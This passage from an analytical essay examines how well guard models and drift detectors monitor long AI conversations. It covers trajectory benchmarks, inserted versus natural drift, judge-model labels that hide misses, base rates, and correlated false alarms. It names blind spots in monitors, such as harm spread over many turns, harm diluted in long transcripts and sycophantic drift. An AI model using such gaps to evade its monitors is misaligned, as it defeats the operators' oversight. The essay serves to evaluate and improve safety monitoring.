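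*StepGuard* (2026) reports results on trajectories, the full records of what an agent did during a task, rather than single messages. Averaged over three benchmarks, Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of 19.1 and Llama Guard 3 had 15.7, while GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, had 84.4. GPT-5.4's much higher score implies that the trajectories contained evidence the guard models missed. On one benchmark, Qwen3Guard's accuracy was 53.2 percent and its F1 score was 7.3, which together imply that correct flags made up less than 2 percent of all cases.

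These low scores can't be attributed to length alone, because agent records also differ in kind from the chats used to train most guards. Llama Guard's average F1 was higher on single steps, at 54.2, as expected if dilution were the cause, but those tests used different data. Qwen3Guard scored 0 on one set of single steps and 77.3 on the other.

Averages can also hide a guard's failure to detect the type of harm an operator cares about. ServiceNow's paper *AprielGuard* reduces the labels in every benchmark to safe or unsafe, because the datasets define their categories of harm in incompatible ways. This makes the guards comparable, but a guard can score well and still miss one category completely.

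### Inserted passages and natural drift

The *LongGuard* tests vary text length and are the best evidence that guards detect less in long texts. But the researchers inserted the unsafe passages, so no model had drifted and nothing in the text changed gradually.

The tests also score each verdict against the passage's original label, which assumes that the surrounding text never changes what the passage means. They therefore can't include cases like "Yes, go tonight", where earlier turns make the reply dangerous. They can measure how much accuracy a guard loses by reading more text, but not whether the added context helps it.

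The filler may also make the false-positive rates look lower than they would be in practice. *LongGuard* discarded any filler that a guard flagged. This removed the harmless passages most likely to set off a false alarm, which a real 300-message conversation would still contain.

No published study seems to have let drift arise by itself over a long conversation and then scored a guard model on the result. Several come close in different ways.

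*Beyond Simulations* (2026) is probably the closest match, because it examines 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a deployed mental health support chatbot with a separate guard. The guard is a classifier trained on real usage data. But the study is about how the system handles users' risk of suicide and self-injury, not whether the guard would detect a change in Ash's own behaviour.

*ContextEcho* (2026) measures drift in real coding sessions but does not test a guard model on them. The researchers took snapshots of one 1,242-turn session at 12 points and asked the model the same 25 test questions at each point. A judge model scored how much the answers still sounded like the usual assistant, on a scale from 0 to 3. Across 23 models, the average drift ranged from −0.15 to 0.83 points, so some models hardly changed.

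In many cases the change appeared early and did not keep growing. If the model has already changed by turn 5, a reviewer that compares its replies at turns 5 and 150 may find no difference.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) ran into the same problem when it tested automatic drift detectors. The model's reasoning began to worsen at turn 1, before the detectors had any record of normal behaviour to compare it with. The researchers therefore removed this background decline and introduced drift on a schedule, with the first change at turn 34.

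One detector used CUSUM, which adds up small deviations from a reference level and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The other raised an alarm when a second measure crossed a fixed limit. The researchers developed both detectors on GPT-4o mini and applied them unchanged to two other models.

| Detector | Model | Drifting dialogues detected (of 18) | Stable dialogues wrongly flagged (of 12) |
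|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | Llama 3 70B | 6 | not reported |
| CUSUM | Gemma 3 12B | 1 | not reported |
| Fixed limit | Llama 3 70B | 11 | 6 |
| Fixed limit | Gemma 3 12B | 16 | 3 |

On Llama 3, the fixed limit flagged 61 percent of the drifting dialogues but also half of the stable ones, which is hardly better than guessing. All these rates are rough because there were so few dialogues. The design was part of the problem, since one version of the monitor needed so many turns to set its baseline that it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40. The test concerns the quality of reasoning and the detectors aren't guard models, but it is the most direct attempt among these studies to detect gradual change. Its rules did not transfer well between models.

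*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, 2026) separates gradual evidence from length better than the *LongGuard* texts do, although its conversations contain no scheduled drift. Peart worked with three community mental health workers to design nine scenarios around the same everyday conversation of 21 turns. The user gives five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, either in one message or spread over the conversation. Length and content stay nearly the same either way.

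In more than 7,400 conversations with six widely used models, safeguarding was worse when the signs were spread out. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 had a smaller gap than the others. They met the workers' standards in 68 to 97 percent of conversations with the signs together and 59 to 87 percent with the signs spread out. These are primary models answering a user, so the result doesn't show how a guard model would perform. But a researcher could test whether a guard can combine weak evidence from several turns by giving it the same pairs of conversations.

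A test of drift would also need labels for the assistant's turns. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) provides such labels from 449 sessions with a voice assistant for older adults. The researchers marked 455 of 4,338 assistant turns as drift. In sessions on physical wellness, drift rose from 3 percent of turns at the start to a peak of 38 percent about two thirds of the way through. In sessions about the user's past, it never rose above 6 percent. Drift also varied by subject in the simulated conversations where Lu and colleagues measured it along the Assistant Axis. But the voice assistant sessions averaged fewer than ten assistant turns, and the study did not test a guard model either.

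### When another model supplies the right answers

Calculating recall requires labels for which items are unsafe. Human labelling is slow and expensive, so researchers often use another model to label the items. The resulting figure measures the guard model's agreement with that model.

According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the 78 percent figure for Claude's self-assessment covers only conversations that a more resource-intensive classifier had flagged. It therefore excludes any harmful conversation that the classifier missed.

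Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful, the reference classifier flags 800 of them, and a guard catches 78 percent of those 800, or 624. The published figure would be 78 percent, but the guard's true recall could be anywhere from 62 percent, if it catches none of the other 200, to 82 percent, if it catches all of them. The true figure is more likely to be in the lower part of this range because models tend to miss the same cases.

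A drifted conversation could easily be among the 200. If the reference model also reads the whole transcript, dilution may affect it too, and both models may miss harm that builds gradually. The evaluation would then show good agreement between them.

Checking the reference labels by hand can reveal such errors, depending on which items people check. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to score ChatGPT's replies in real health conversations from four countries. The researchers chose another company's model as the judge so that no provider's model would be scoring that provider's own replies. One of them read 100 sampled conversations per country and found a concrete failure in all 128 that the judge had labelled high-risk.

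That is strong evidence that the judge's high-risk labels were correct. The researchers point out that it doesn't cover risky replies the judge missed, and argue that such misses would only make their estimates of risk too low. That is a reasonable defence of an estimate of how common bad advice is, but not of a recall figure, because recall is supposed to count those misses. The judge was also given only the last five turns, so it may have missed risks that depended on something said earlier.

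A measured change in safety can depend on which judge scores the replies. In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (2026), researchers gave a small Qwen model 200 harmful prompts padded with neutral text, then repeated the test after deleting most of the model's stored computation for the prompt. A keyword search for refusal phrases showed that refusals had dropped by 17.5 percentage points, but a classifier showed no change in safety on the same replies.

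A human annotator settled the 56 cases in which the two judges disagreed. This uses the annotator's time efficiently, but it leaves out every reply that both judges got wrong, which would include any correlated failures.

A sample that includes both flagged and unflagged items avoids these problems, although human labellers don't always agree with each other. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Gemini 3 labelled 391,000 real chat messages with 28 codes for the behaviour of users and chatbots. The researchers compared its labels with 560 of their own using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

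Gemini's agreement with the researchers, measured by kappa, was 0.566, while the researchers' agreement with each other, on a related measure, was 0.613. So Gemini did nearly as well as another person would have, but the researchers often disagreed about what counts as behaviour such as encouraging a delusion. A guard that copied Gemini's labels perfectly would still agree with the researchers only moderately.

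Clinicians labelled all the data for *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), which comprised 9,348 turns in 662 conversations. This avoids relying on a judge model but takes a lot of expert time. The conversations were partly synthetic and averaged only 14 turns. If each conversation had 300 messages, the same amount of labelling would cover about 31 conversations, too few to measure a guard's recall precisely if drift occurs in only some of them.

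### Rare harms and false alarms

The probability that a flagged conversation is harmful depends on the base rate, which is the share of all conversations that are harmful. An operator therefore can't work out that probability from a recall figure alone, even an accurate one.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations is harmful, and a guard has a recall of 78 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Of 100,000 conversations, 100 are harmful and the guard flags 78 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 safe ones, so only 78 of its 1,077 flags, or about 7 percent, are correct.

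The general formula, with *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate, is:

share of flags that are correct = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The next table keeps recall at 78 percent and changes the other two numbers.

| Share of conversations that are harmful | Correct flags, 1% false-positive rate | F1, 1% false-positive rate | Correct flags, 0.05% false-positive rate |
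|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.7% | 87 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 89.7% | 83 | 99.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 44.1% | 56 | 94.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.2% | 13 | 61.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 2 | 13.5% |

The guard's F1 score falls from 87 in the first row to 13 in the fourth, although the guard hasn't changed. About 65 percent of the prompts in Young's test are harmful, so F1 scores from such a test can't be used to predict F1 in real traffic. Recall and the false-positive rate should change less between the test and real traffic, as long as the texts are similar.

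The last column uses the 0.05 percent refusal rate of the newest classifier from Cunningham and colleagues on production traffic. That classifier looks for a narrow set of harms, so a guard with a broader policy may not be able to match that rate.

If 7 percent of flags are correct, a guard is still useful for choosing which conversations human reviewers read. A reviewer would find one harmful conversation in 14 flagged, compared with one in 1,000 chosen at random. But an operator who automatically blocked every flagged conversation would interrupt nearly 13 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

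A second review can remove many of the false alarms. *CARE* (2026) describes such a process for customer-service conversations. An outside model looks for suspicious cases, and a separate step must then confirm each one, with "inconclusive" as a possible verdict. In the example above, a second reviewer who confirmed 90 percent of the flagged harmful cases and 10 percent of the flagged safe ones would leave 70 correct flags and 100 false ones. The share of flags that are correct would rise from 7 to 41 percent, but 8 more harmful conversations would be missed. The second review also can't recover the 22 that the first step missed.

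Some guards return a probability instead of a label, but the meaning of that probability also depends on the base rate. A score of 0.9 may mean that 90 percent of the test items with that score were harmful. If half of the test set was harmful, a score of 0.9 multiplies the odds of harm by nine. In traffic where 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful, the same evidence raises the probability of harm to only about 0.9 percent. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which describes a classifier for psychological risk factors in chatbots' replies, warns against assuming that probabilities stay accurate in deployment, for similar reasons.

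An operator could measure the real rates by having people read conversations, but misses are much harder to find than false alarms. In the example, reading 1,000 flagged conversations would turn up about 72 harmful ones, enough for a fair estimate of how many flags are correct. But only 22 of the 98,923 unflagged conversations are misses, so a reviewer would have to read about 4,500 of them to find one. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* recommends testing on synthetic and outside data instead, because routine manual review exposes users' private conversations. The operator then has no direct measure of what the guard misses in real traffic.

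### Many checks on one conversation

A published false-positive rate usually applies to one item, while a guard may check every reply in a long conversation. If a guard makes 64 independent checks on a safe conversation, each with a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.47

So the guard model would flag almost half of all safe conversations of this length. It would flag 78 percent of safe 300-message conversations, which contain 150 replies each.

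A guard seems less likely to miss a drifted model entirely when the model writes several unsafe replies. If the model writes five and the guard has an independent 78 percent chance of catching each, it would miss all five only 0.05 percent of the time.

Neither calculation is realistic, because repeated checks on one conversation are not independent. The user, the subject, the primary model's style, and the guard's weights and policy all stay the same, so whatever causes the guard to make an error at turn 20 is likely to cause one again at turn 22. If the guard reads the whole conversation each time, its input also barely changes between checks. At turn 200, the input is everything it read at turn 199 plus one new message.

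At the other extreme, suppose the guard always gives the same verdict throughout a conversation. It then wrongly flags 1 percent of safe conversations, whether it checks them once or 64 times. It also misses 22 percent of drifted conversations, however many unsafe replies they contain.

Real guards probably fall between these extremes. Suppose 90 percent of safe conversations are on ordinary subjects, with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent per check, and the other 10 percent are on sensitive ones, such as crime fiction or medicine, with a rate of 9.1 percent. The average is still 1 percent per check. After 64 checks, the guard will have flagged 6 percent of the ordinary conversations and nearly all the sensitive ones, or about 16 percent of all safe conversations. The same users get most of the false alarms, and a novelist who writes about murder might see them in every session.

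Misses can concentrate in the same way. A guard would have an average recall of 78 percent if it caught 97 percent of unsafe replies in four-fifths of conversations but only 2 percent in the rest, where the harm consists of excessive praise or depends on an early turn. If each conversation contained five unsafe replies, the guard would almost never miss all five in the first group, but it would miss all five in about 90 percent of the second. About 18 percent of drifted conversations would go undetected, compared with 0.05 percent if misses were independent.

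The labels from the voice assistant show that drift itself can cluster strongly in some sessions. About 10.5 percent of assistant turns were drift. If these turns had been spread at random over sessions of equal length, roughly 66 percent of sessions would have contained at least one. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* reports drift in only 160 of 449 sessions, or 36 percent, and a minority of sessions with frequent drift accounted for much of the total. Unequal session lengths would explain part of the difference.

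Because of this clustering, a thousand labelled replies from ten conversations also provide much less information about a guard than a thousand replies from separate conversations. One unusual conversation among the ten can change the result by several points. In MindGuard's test, for example, the 42 unsafe messages came from only 17 conversations. For long conversations, an operator needs to know what share of whole conversations a guard wrongly flags and what share of drifted ones it never flags, measured separately for each range of lengths.
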